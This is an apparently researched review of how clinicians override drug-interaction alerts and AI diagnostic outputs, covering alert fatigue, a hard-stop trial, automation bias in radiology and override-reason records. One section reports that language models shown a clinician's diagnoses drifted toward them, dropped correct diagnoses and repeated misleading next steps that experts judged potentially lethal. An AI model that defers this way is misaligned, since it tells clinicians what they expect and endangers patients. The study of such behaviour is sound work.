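The most common reason, given for 44% of the overrides in primary care, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as the alert recommended. Slight's team took 121 of these overrides that had passed the first review and searched the charts for the promised test. They set a deadline for each test, such as three days for methotrexate levels and three weeks for warfarin patients' clotting tests. Doctors had ordered the test in time in only 43 cases (36%).

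Monitoring makes such an override reasonable because a doctor who sees a drug level rising can stop the drug before it does much damage, which lowers O. If nobody orders the test, the patient faces the full risk. Monitoring is a more credible reason for an override in intensive care, where patients are closely monitored anyway.

Prescribers who promised to adjust a dose followed through more often, in 21 of 35 cases. Despite their experience, staff physicians followed through on only about half of their appropriate overrides, compared with about three-quarters for other prescribers. Across the whole sample, only 43% of overrides were both appropriate at the first review and backed by the action or evidence that the reviewers looked for.

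### Alert fatigue

Researchers often blame these failures on alert fatigue, in which people exposed to too many irrelevant alerts stop paying attention to the important ones. This explanation is plausible, but researchers have rarely tested it. Ray and colleagues found that only one of the 22 reviews they examined gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a large, lasting fall in *appropriate* responses, not just a high override rate.

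Doctors fatigued by alerts would probably override all kinds at similar rates. Doctors in the Boston intensive care units overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only about 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they were still telling the alerts apart. Fatigue seems more likely at the Alabama hospital, where prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening allergic reactions and 98.9% of the others. Physicians told the researchers that they could often predict an alert and would click any reason to get past it.

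The largest direct test is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). It covered three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 drug alerts.

The share of reminders that clinicians accepted was about 30% lower for each extra reminder they received per visit. On that estimate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. It did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw.

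These results support the idea that irrelevant and repeated messages wear people down, but the study compared different clinicians with different patients. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts were more likely to accept reminders, which is evidence against this idea. The study provides little evidence about drug alerts themselves, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

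People might also respond to an alert less often as they grow used to it. Ancker and colleagues found no such decline for six newly introduced reminders, but they cite another study in which the response rate for an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Whether responses decline may therefore depend on the alert.

Staff may also dismiss a relevant alert because it appears at the wrong moment. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

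### A trial of a near-hard stop

One way to keep doctors from wrongly overriding a serious warning is to make the override impossible. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals between August 2006 and February 2007, and published it in 2010. They studied the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

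Nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners took part. Strom and Schinnar (2011) explain in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that half of them got a new alert that blocked any order combining the two drugs. Under the alert, the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, in which case prescribers were to call the pharmacy. They could also bypass it by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. The control group saw no alert, but pharmacists phoned them about the risk, as was already the hospital's practice.

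The block had a strong effect. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts, or 57%. In the control group, they did not reorder it within ten minutes after 20 of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert, or 13.5%. The difference narrowed after the first three months but lasted until the end of the trial.

The ten-minute limit makes the comparison less exact. Some pharmacists may not have phoned clinicians in the control group that quickly, and some clinicians in the block group may have obtained the drug later. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

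#### Why the ethics board stopped it

The researchers checked monthly for patients whose treatment the block had delayed and found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got their warfarin one and three days late. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reported that none of the patients came to harm.

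The university's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial early. At the start, its members had been so confident in the alert that they questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

Stopping was a defensible precaution, since four of the only 52 patients affected by the block had missed treatment they needed. But the trial could not show whether the block did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that finding out how many patients bled after receiving both drugs would require reviewing their records. The block may have been worth four delays that caused no detectable injury if it prevented even a few serious bleeds, but it may have prevented very little if the patients who took both drugs were already closely monitored.

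#### When to forbid an override

Preventing doctors from overriding an alert also blocks the overrides that patients need. The Philadelphia researchers anticipated this and allowed two exceptions, yet four patients still went without treatment. The alert's main text mentioned only the pharmacy, and clinicians used the pneumonia exception just seven times. The software did nothing further after blocking an order, even if the clinician gave up, forgot, or assumed that a colleague would sort it out.

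A hard stop therefore makes most sense for drug pairs that hardly any patient needs, or where another drug works as well and a delay is harmless. Once doctors in Boston were free to override severe interaction alerts, reviewers approved only one of their 193 overrides, which is a good argument for hard stops in such cases.

When some patients urgently need the combination, the block should automatically send the order to a pharmacist, who must decide by a deadline, so that treatment does not depend on a busy doctor making a phone call. Nobody tested this in Philadelphia. It would add to pharmacists' work, but far less than reviewing every alert would, because the two drugs triggered the block only 194 times in six months.

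## AI diagnosis: what happens when doctors reject or follow it

Most AI systems that read medical images give only a verdict, unlike drug alerts, which apply written rules that a doctor can check against the patient's chart. A doctor who sees something different in the image therefore has to decide which reading to trust. In experiments, doctors follow wrong verdicts and reject correct ones, often in the same session.

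### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The group sizes and experience levels in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication.

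| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 80% | 20% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81% | 25% |
| 5 very experienced | Nearly 11 years | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated the danger.

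These figures probably exaggerate the problem in hospitals. A real system that gave wrong ratings for 30% of images would not stay in use for long, and a wrong BI-RADS category does not always mean a missed cancer. The experiment also compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the drop could come from harder images. However, radiologists may find errors harder to catch when errors are rare.

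The radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions by giving a different rating. The rates in the table imply that, on the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time and the very experienced group about 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have given the right rating 70% of the time.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, included the missing comparison by having nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

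### Lung clots in routine practice

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines overrides at a large American hospital system that introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The software checks chest scans for pulmonary embolism, the condition in Dr Parker's hypothetical case. If it finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area. But radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the software worked mainly as a second reader.

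The researchers had AI results for 53,880 scans.

| AI result | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | 8.9% of scans | 1.7% of scans | 16% |
| No clot | 1.6% of scans | 87.8% of scans | 1.8% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. Much of the gap may reflect how rare clots are. A radiologist who ignored the AI and diagnosed clots in the usual 10% of scans would still agree with about 90% of its negative results. Radiologists overrode the AI almost equally often in each direction, rejecting roughly 940 of its positive results and diagnosing clots in roughly 850 scans it had marked negative.

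Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second. The rate then roughly levelled off. Radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, stopped checking it carefully, or worried about blame for a missed clot, but the data don't show which.

Individual radiologists still differed widely after five years, with some rejecting half of the positive findings and others almost none. Men rejected 18% on average and women 12%, while years of experience made no clear difference, unlike in the mammogram experiment. The researchers also tracked how often each radiologist hovered the mouse over the AI's key image. Radiologists who hovered on 8% of alerts and those who hovered on 45% both rejected about 19% of positive findings, while a group in between rejected 9%. The first two groups may have reached the same rate in opposite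 ways, one by ignoring the software and the other by checking it closely.

The share of scans with a diagnosed clot hardly changed after the rollout. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, but more of the later scans came from emergency departments and the period included the pandemic, so the increase does not show that the AI caused harm.

#### What later scans can and cannot settle

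The researchers checked how disagreements turned out by looking at patients who had another scan within 30 days, but only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) did. A chart caption in the paper gives 4,095, which seems to include patients scanned before the rollout. The published percentages are consistent with the following small groups.

| First scan | Patients rescanned | Second scan: both found a clot | Only the radiologist did | Neither did |
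|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist rejected the AI's clot | About 26 | 31% | 4% | 65% |
| Radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found | About 48 | 15% | 31% | 54% |

Later scans appeared to support about two-thirds of the rejections but cast doubt on more than half of the added diagnoses. The evidence against the added diagnoses is weak, because blood thinners give the body time to dissolve a clot before the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second scan in only 36% of cases. A clear second scan therefore does not show that the first diagnosis was wrong. New clots can also form between scans, so the radiologist may have been right to reject a finding even if the second scan is positive.

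The rescanned patients were not typical either. Doctors presumably order another scan when a patient gets worse or the first result is in doubt, and disagreements led to more repeat scans than agreements did. The second scan also went through the same AI, which could repeat its mistake. A panel of specialists rereading the original scans, without seeing the AI's or the doctor's diagnosis, would be a better check on the overrides.

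### Whether a doctor with AI beats either alone

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report the largest radiology experiment on this question. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, since most chest conditions have no definitive test.

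The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance, while showing them the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions but combined those predictions badly with their own assessments. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

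Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence even though both had looked at the same X-ray. To illustrate the second mistake, suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1:4, and a faint shadow on the X-ray quadruples the odds to 1:1, or 50%. If the AI then flags pneumonia because of the same shadow, the chance should stay at 50%. A radiologist who counts the flag as new evidence of equal strength quadruples the odds again, to 4:1, or 80%.

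In the researchers' model, radiologists who underweight the AI would lose some of its benefit, but this alone could not make them perform worse than they would without it. Double-counting can lower their performance, which may explain why assistance sometimes did harm.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same radiologists using a simpler measure of accuracy: whether each judgment fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' verdict. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and so did those whose confidence matched their accuracy. Radiologists who know how often they are wrong are probably better at choosing when to defer to the AI.

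#### Two meta-analyses with different comparisons

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Results varied widely between experiments, and most used simpler systems than today's language models, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

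A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), seems more favourable. It covers 420 papers, and AI agents update it as new studies appear. It finds that people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a doctor can improve with AI and still do worse than the AI alone. In the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with the model scored only two percentage points higher than physicians without it, and well below the model alone.

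If a doctor will make the diagnosis regardless, the comparison that matters to a hospital is between doctors with AI and doctors without it. There is good evidence that AI helps doctors in some detection tasks. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. But the trial did not test AI alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists' overrides contributed.

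#### Trials with language models

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a language-model system that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it. One of the researchers works for the vendor. The unassisted doctors could not look anything up, which probably made the system appear more useful.

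When the system's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see the suggestion made the same mistake 38.8% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the errors that look like automation bias would therefore have happened anyway, because the cases the AI got wrong also misled doctors working without it.

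*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which incorrect recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of training in AI.

Few studies measure how often people reject correct advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. The participants rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the rejection rate may be slightly too high and the acceptance rate slightly too low. They also recruited participants online without checking their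 credentials.

About 77% of the rejections were right, but only because the researchers had made more than half of the recommendations wrong. Suppose the same people used an AI that was right 95% of the time, and rejected correct and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before. For every 1,000 recommendations, they would reject about 156 correct ones and 25 wrong ones, so only 14% of their rejections would be right. They would probably trust a better system more, but how much more is unclear.

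### Who is more accurate, and whether their errors overlap

These mixed results are easier to understand if we look only at the cases where doctor and AI disagree. In an invented example from Amoei and colleagues, only the doctor is wrong in 8% of cases, only the AI is wrong in 6%, and both are wrong in 1.5%, so the doctor's total error rate is 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, so the two disagree in 14% of cases. Always following the AI gives the right answer in 8 of every 14 disagreements, or 57%. A doctor who makes the final decision therefore has to settle more than 57% of disagreements correctly to do better than the AI alone. In general, if D is the share of cases that only the doctor gets wrong and M is the share that only the AI gets wrong, the requirement for beating the AI is:

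Share of disagreements settled correctly > D / (D + M)

If a better AI reduces M from 6% to 1%, the requirement rises to 89%. Few doctors are likely to meet it, especially if they tend to stick to their first reading. This probably explains the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. People who start from their own view and occasionally change it do well when they are the better judge, but badly when the AI is.

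The overlap between the doctor's errors and the AI's limits what good overrides can achieve. In the example, a doctor who settled every disagreement correctly would still be wrong in the 1.5% of cases where both made the same mistake, because nothing would prompt a second look. If the doctor also made all of the AI's errors, M would be zero and every override would be a mistake.

In practice, doctors and AI make some of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite research showing that breast cancers radiologists find hard to detect are also hard for AI. They also cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. A doctor may therefore be a better check on a language model than a second model.

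### Recording one's own reading first

The most common advice is for doctors to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This keeps their first diagnosis independent of the AI's and creates a record of whether they changed it afterward.

Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's does not reliably protect doctors from bad advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judge X-rays of the arm and hand for signs of injury or disease. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, as it was on nine of the 21 examinations. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it does not show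 whether the order helped.

In one version of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists also assessed cases alone before seeing the AI's predictions. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality. The main reason for doctors to record their own reading first is therefore that, without it, a reviewer can't tell whether a doctor who agreed with a wrong AI prediction was misled by it or had made the same mistake independently.

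### Showing uncertainty and reasons

Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the radiology society that published his experiment, that AI systems should show the probability of each output. He also suggested teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Probabilities seem useful because a doctor has more reason to override a 55% finding than a 99% one.

However, Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's probabilities, and the uncertain predictions were the ones that made their judgments worse. A prediction near 50% should have little influence on a confident radiologist, but these predictions seem to have done harm anyway. One possible remedy is to hide predictions in the harmful range.

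Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists actually use AI, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar proposal to separate the two roles, according to RSNA (2025). Doctors would then be unable to override the AI at the time of diagnosis in the cases it handles alone. The calculation by Agarwal and colleagues assumes that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes. If training could correct those mistakes, many more cases would benefit from a radiologist working with AI.

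Explanations have a similar problem, since a heat map shows which areas of an image influenced the software's diagnosis but not whether it interpreted them correctly. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit, but the study tested only four radiologists on 200 cropped images. A heat map is probably most useful when it exposes an obvious mistake, such as a diagnosis based on a label or the edge of the film.

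### A second reader for disagreements

Amoei and colleagues recommend sending each disagreement to an independent second clinician. This is close to Kempt and Nagel's rule, and the case for it is mostly theoretical. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied pairs of radiologists who discussed mammograms with and without AI, but half of the women in the sample had cancer. In real screening, well under 1% do, so doctors would see a very different mix of warnings.

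Workload should not prevent a second radiologist from reviewing disagreements in a system like the one for lung clots, where radiologists and AI disagreed on about 3.3% of scans, or one in 30. For this to work, the second reader should not know which opinion came from the AI, and preferably should not see either opinion until they have recorded their own.

### When the AI repeats what the doctor told it

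Doctors often describe their own suspicions when they consult a language model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how this changes the model's answers. They gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models in 21 configurations, first without any clinician input and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They told the models to do their own analysis.

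The answers still moved towards the clinician's. The share that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 66% to 94%. When an expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20 percentage points more often, though they may partly have been copying it. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5 points less often on average. This drop ranged from 30 points for GPT-4o to almost none for Gemini 3 Pro.

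An AI's agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right if the AI has seen the doctor's diagnosis. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases. An AI that answers without seeing the diagnosis agrees with 85% of the doctor's correct diagnoses and 10% of the wrong ones, so its agreement raises the chance that the doctor is right to 97%. If an AI that has seen the diagnosis agrees with 95% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance to only 88%. This AI also confirms five times as many wrong diagnoses.

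On average, the models also repeated 32% of the misleading next steps that expert reviewers thought could lead to death. Lopez and colleagues reduced this to 5% by running each model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the answers. Telling three models that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input.

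A simpler precaution is to get the AI's answer before telling it what the doctor thinks. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model gave every one of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them before answering, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. The doctor can still record a diagnosis first, as long as the software does not pass it to the model.

### Auditing the overlap on a hospital's own cases

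Published accuracy figures don't show whether an AI will catch the mistakes of a particular hospital's doctors. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose an audit before a hospital adopts a language model. Doctors diagnose a set of cases without AI, and the model diagnoses the same cases from the same information. Reviewers compare both with a reference diagnosis and record whether the doctor, the model, both, or neither was correct. The hospital then repeats the audit with doctors using the model, to learn how they respond to its advice.

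The main test is whether shared errors are more common than chance would predict. In the invented example, if errors were independent, they would coincide in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The example's rate is 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as high. Amoei and colleagues suggest a ratio of 1.2 as one possible limit, above which a model would be rejected, with a stricter limit for cases where errors could cause serious harm.

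The ratio could lead a hospital to reject an excellent model. Suppose doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and a model is wrong in only 1%, all of which the doctors also get wrong. By chance, both would be wrong in 0.095% of cases, so the ratio is about 10.5 and the model fails badly. Yet following the model would cut the error rate from 9.5% to 1%. The share of the doctors' errors that the model catches and the number of new errors it introduces seem better grounds for a decision, and the same audit provides both.

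The audit would also have to be large. At the error rates in the example, a model whose errors were independent would convincingly pass the 1.2 test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have specialists check that many cases, and they would have to repeat the work after major updates. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit. But even a small audit could reveal a type of case that both the doctors and the model often get wrong, and it would make sense to require a second doctor for those cases.

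### Whether doctors lose the skill to override

All of these methods depend on doctors who can diagnose without AI. The most discussed evidence that doctors may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

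Margondai and colleagues summarise the objections to the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled. The study justifies further investigation but does not prove that doctors lost skill.

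In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) describe a better test. Their "skilling effect" is the difference between doctors' results just after they lose access to AI and the results they would have had if they had never used it. To measure it, researchers would randomly assign some doctors to use AI throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. The same design would show whether doctors get better or worse at using AI with practice, which the lung-clot study could not determine. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

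Research on pilots suggests that automation can weaken the skills people need to override it. Margondai and colleagues cite a study which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but made them worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

A modest loss of skill could make a doctor's objections much less informative. In the earlier example, the system erred in 5% of cases, and the operator disagreed with 80% of its errors and 10% of its correct outputs. The operator was therefore right in 30% of disagreements. If a decline in skill changed those rates to 60% and 15%, the operator would be right in only 17% of disagreements. The operator would catch fewer errors and have less reason to act on a disagreement.

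Doctors could maintain their diagnostic skills by practising on old cases with known outcomes, much as pilots rehearse failures in simulators. These could include cases that the AI got wrong, so that doctors also practise recognising its errors. Trainees may need this practice most, because a doctor who has always worked with AI may never have learned to diagnose without it. Hospitals could instead have doctors work without AI on some days, but if the AI improves detection, patients on those days would get worse care.

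## How hospitals record overrides and rewrite the rules

An override record is an account of a doctor's decision to override an alert. A good one can guide the next clinician who treats the patient and help the hospital fix its software, but many hospitals record little more than the name of the alert and a reason picked from a menu.

### What an override record is for

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) describes hospitals' common motives for asking doctors why they overrode an alert. A pharmacist who can see why a doctor ordered a risky drug combination may not need to phone and ask. If the patient is harmed, the record is evidence in a malpractice claim of what the doctor knew at the time. Some hospitals hope that having to justify an override will make doctors consider it more carefully. The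 people who maintain the software can also use the reasons to find faulty alerts.

These purposes conflict to some extent. A doctor worried about a lawsuit has an incentive to choose "benefit outweighs risk" even if the real reason was that the alert made no sense, and then the software team learns nothing. Airlines have a similar problem with pilots' reports and reduce it by protecting the pilots' identities. Hospitals could try the same, within the legal limits on sharing such data.

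A reviewer needs enough information to judge the override as it looked at the time and to find out later what happened. The following record is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Warning, 10 March: trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin. Consider another antibiotic |
| Software | Interaction rule 212, version 7, with the March drug database |
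| Action taken | Dr Osei ordered the antibiotic for five days and lowered the warfarin dose |
| Reason | The bacteria are resistant to the other suitable antibiotics |
| Evidence available | Urine culture of 9 March. INR (a clotting test) of 2.4 that morning, with a target of 2 to 3. No history of bleeding |
| Follow-up promised | INR tests on 13 and 16 March, ordered with the prescription. Dr Osei will read the results |
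| Result, added 24 March | INR of 3.3 on 13 March, so Dr Osei lowered the warfarin again. INR of 2.7 on 16 March. No bleeding, and the infection cleared |

Dr Osei only had to type the reason, because software could fill in most of the rest from the patient's chart. The result has its own row so that reviewers can judge the decision before they read how it turned out. Reviewers who find a complaint about a rule can use the version number to check whether someone has already fixed the rule.

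Hospitals most need to improve how they record promised follow-up. In Boston, Slight and colleagues found that doctors who promised to monitor a patient often failed to order the test in time. Dr Osei's order included the tests, so nobody had to remember them.

### The reasons hospitals offer

Wright and colleagues collected the drug interaction alerts, about 3.1 million in total, that ten US healthcare organisations showed in 2016. Users overrode 91% of them. The sites offered 177 different reasons for an override, with as few as three at one site and 100 at another. Half of the reasons, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant" and "Barrett's esophagus", had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many sites used a single list for every kind of medication alert, some because their software allowed nothing else.

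The table shows the most common categories as shares of the two million reasons that users gave. The last column suggests what a reviewer would still have to find out.

| Category of reason | Share | What a reviewer would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% | Whether anyone ordered the test |
| Not clinically significant | 20% | Whether the alert suits patients like this one |
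| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% | Whether a safer drug would have worked |
| Patient tolerated the drugs before | 6% | Whether the patient took both for long enough |
| Dose adjusted | 5% | Whether the dose changed |
| Unrelated to drug interactions | 4% | Everything |

Some users chose reasons that passed the decision to someone else, such as "defer to pharmacist", although the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist. Others agreed with the alert and planned to stop the older of the two drugs. Some systems did not let them do this from the alert screen, so they had to override the alert and remember to stop the drug afterwards. The log counts both cases as overrides.

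Wright and colleagues recommend a short list of override reasons specific to each pair of drugs, with buttons that order the relevant test. If a doctor defers to a colleague, the software should require the doctor to name that colleague and the colleague to approve the order. Only one of the ten sites had built alerts that let users order precautions directly, and only for a few interactions.

### Why pick-lists get careless answers

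Doctors are usually in the middle of placing an order when the list of override reasons appears, and choosing any item clears the screen. Finding the true reason takes longer than clicking the first one, especially on a long list. Users at the ten sites chose an irrelevant reason about 85,000 times. The number of careless answers is probably much higher, because a careless click on "will monitor" looks the same as an honest one.

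The length of the list only partly explains why users often give no reason for an override. At the site that listed 100 reasons, users gave a reason for 12% of their overrides. Two other sites listed three reasons each, but users gave a reason for 8% of overrides at one and 82% at the other.

Requiring prescribers to give a reason for an override does not guarantee a useful one. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (2007) covers six US Veterans Affairs medical centres that required a reason for overriding the most critical alerts. "No reason provided" made up 53% of the responses, and the researchers rated only 20% of the reasons as useful to a pharmacist checking the order. At two Saudi hospitals, the most common choice was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical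 decision support medication-related alerts* reports that 68% of the typed explanations there were nonsense, such as one letter repeated.

Doctors also use override reasons to postpone a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the study of blood pressure alerts for kidney patients, doctors promised in 650 of the 742 overrides to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Repeating the measurement is often sensible, but the recorded reason does not show whether anyone did it.

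Hospitals could get better explanations for overrides by asking for fewer of them. A few hundred honest explanations are enough to diagnose most faulty alerts, so the software could request a reason for a random tenth of overrides and accept the rest without one. None of these studies tested that idea. It would be more useful for fixing alerts than for determining liability, because most overrides would have no stated reason.

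### A shared classification

When every hospital writes its own list, researchers have trouble comparing results. In July 2024 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency, published a common scheme. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, drew on 30 articles and on 150 reasons from six health systems and software companies, then refined the scheme through interviews and a sorting exercise. ("PC CDS" is patient-centred clinical decision support, which can address patients as well as clinicians.)

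The scheme has six domains:

- The recommendation does not apply to the patient.
- It arrives at a bad time or in the wrong setting.
- The user doubts the evidence behind it.
- The user is concerned about its effect on the patient's health.
- It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values.
- It is inconvenient or not feasible.

This helps separate overrides that point to a faulty rule from those that don't. If many patients decline a screening test because of its cost, the recommendation may still be medically sound, and rewriting it would not make the test cheaper.

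The 2024 categories are for analysts, who sort each hospital's own reasons into them. A follow-up report, *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025), proposes wording that users could see for each of the 28 subdivisions. Some entries have a blank for details, such as the drug or allergy behind a contraindication. The report also suggests how to give each reason a standard code, so that "Inaccurate allergy" at one hospital and "Allergy is erroneous" at another count as the same reason. Only four outside experts, one of them a clinician, commented on the first draft of the wording, and the report leaves pilot tests in health systems to future work.

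Common codes for override reasons would help a hospital discover that an alert bothers doctors elsewhere for the same reason. They would not make the recorded reasons more truthful, because a doctor can select a standardised reason as carelessly as any other.

### Finding broken alerts

The menu option "Inaccurate warning" seems made for detecting faults. Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, checked how staff used it in six intensive care units. It accounted for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, and 22 of the 493 staff who overrode alerts ever chose it. Reviewers examined the 93 cases that involved doses, allergies or drug interactions and judged 61 of the overrides (66%) appropriate.

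Staff were right in 40 of 48 cases involving allergy alerts and 21 of 30 involving dose alerts, but in none of the 15 involving interaction alerts. The last figure is partly due to how reviewers judged overrides. They counted an override as inappropriate if the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely, so hardly any interaction alert could qualify as inaccurate.

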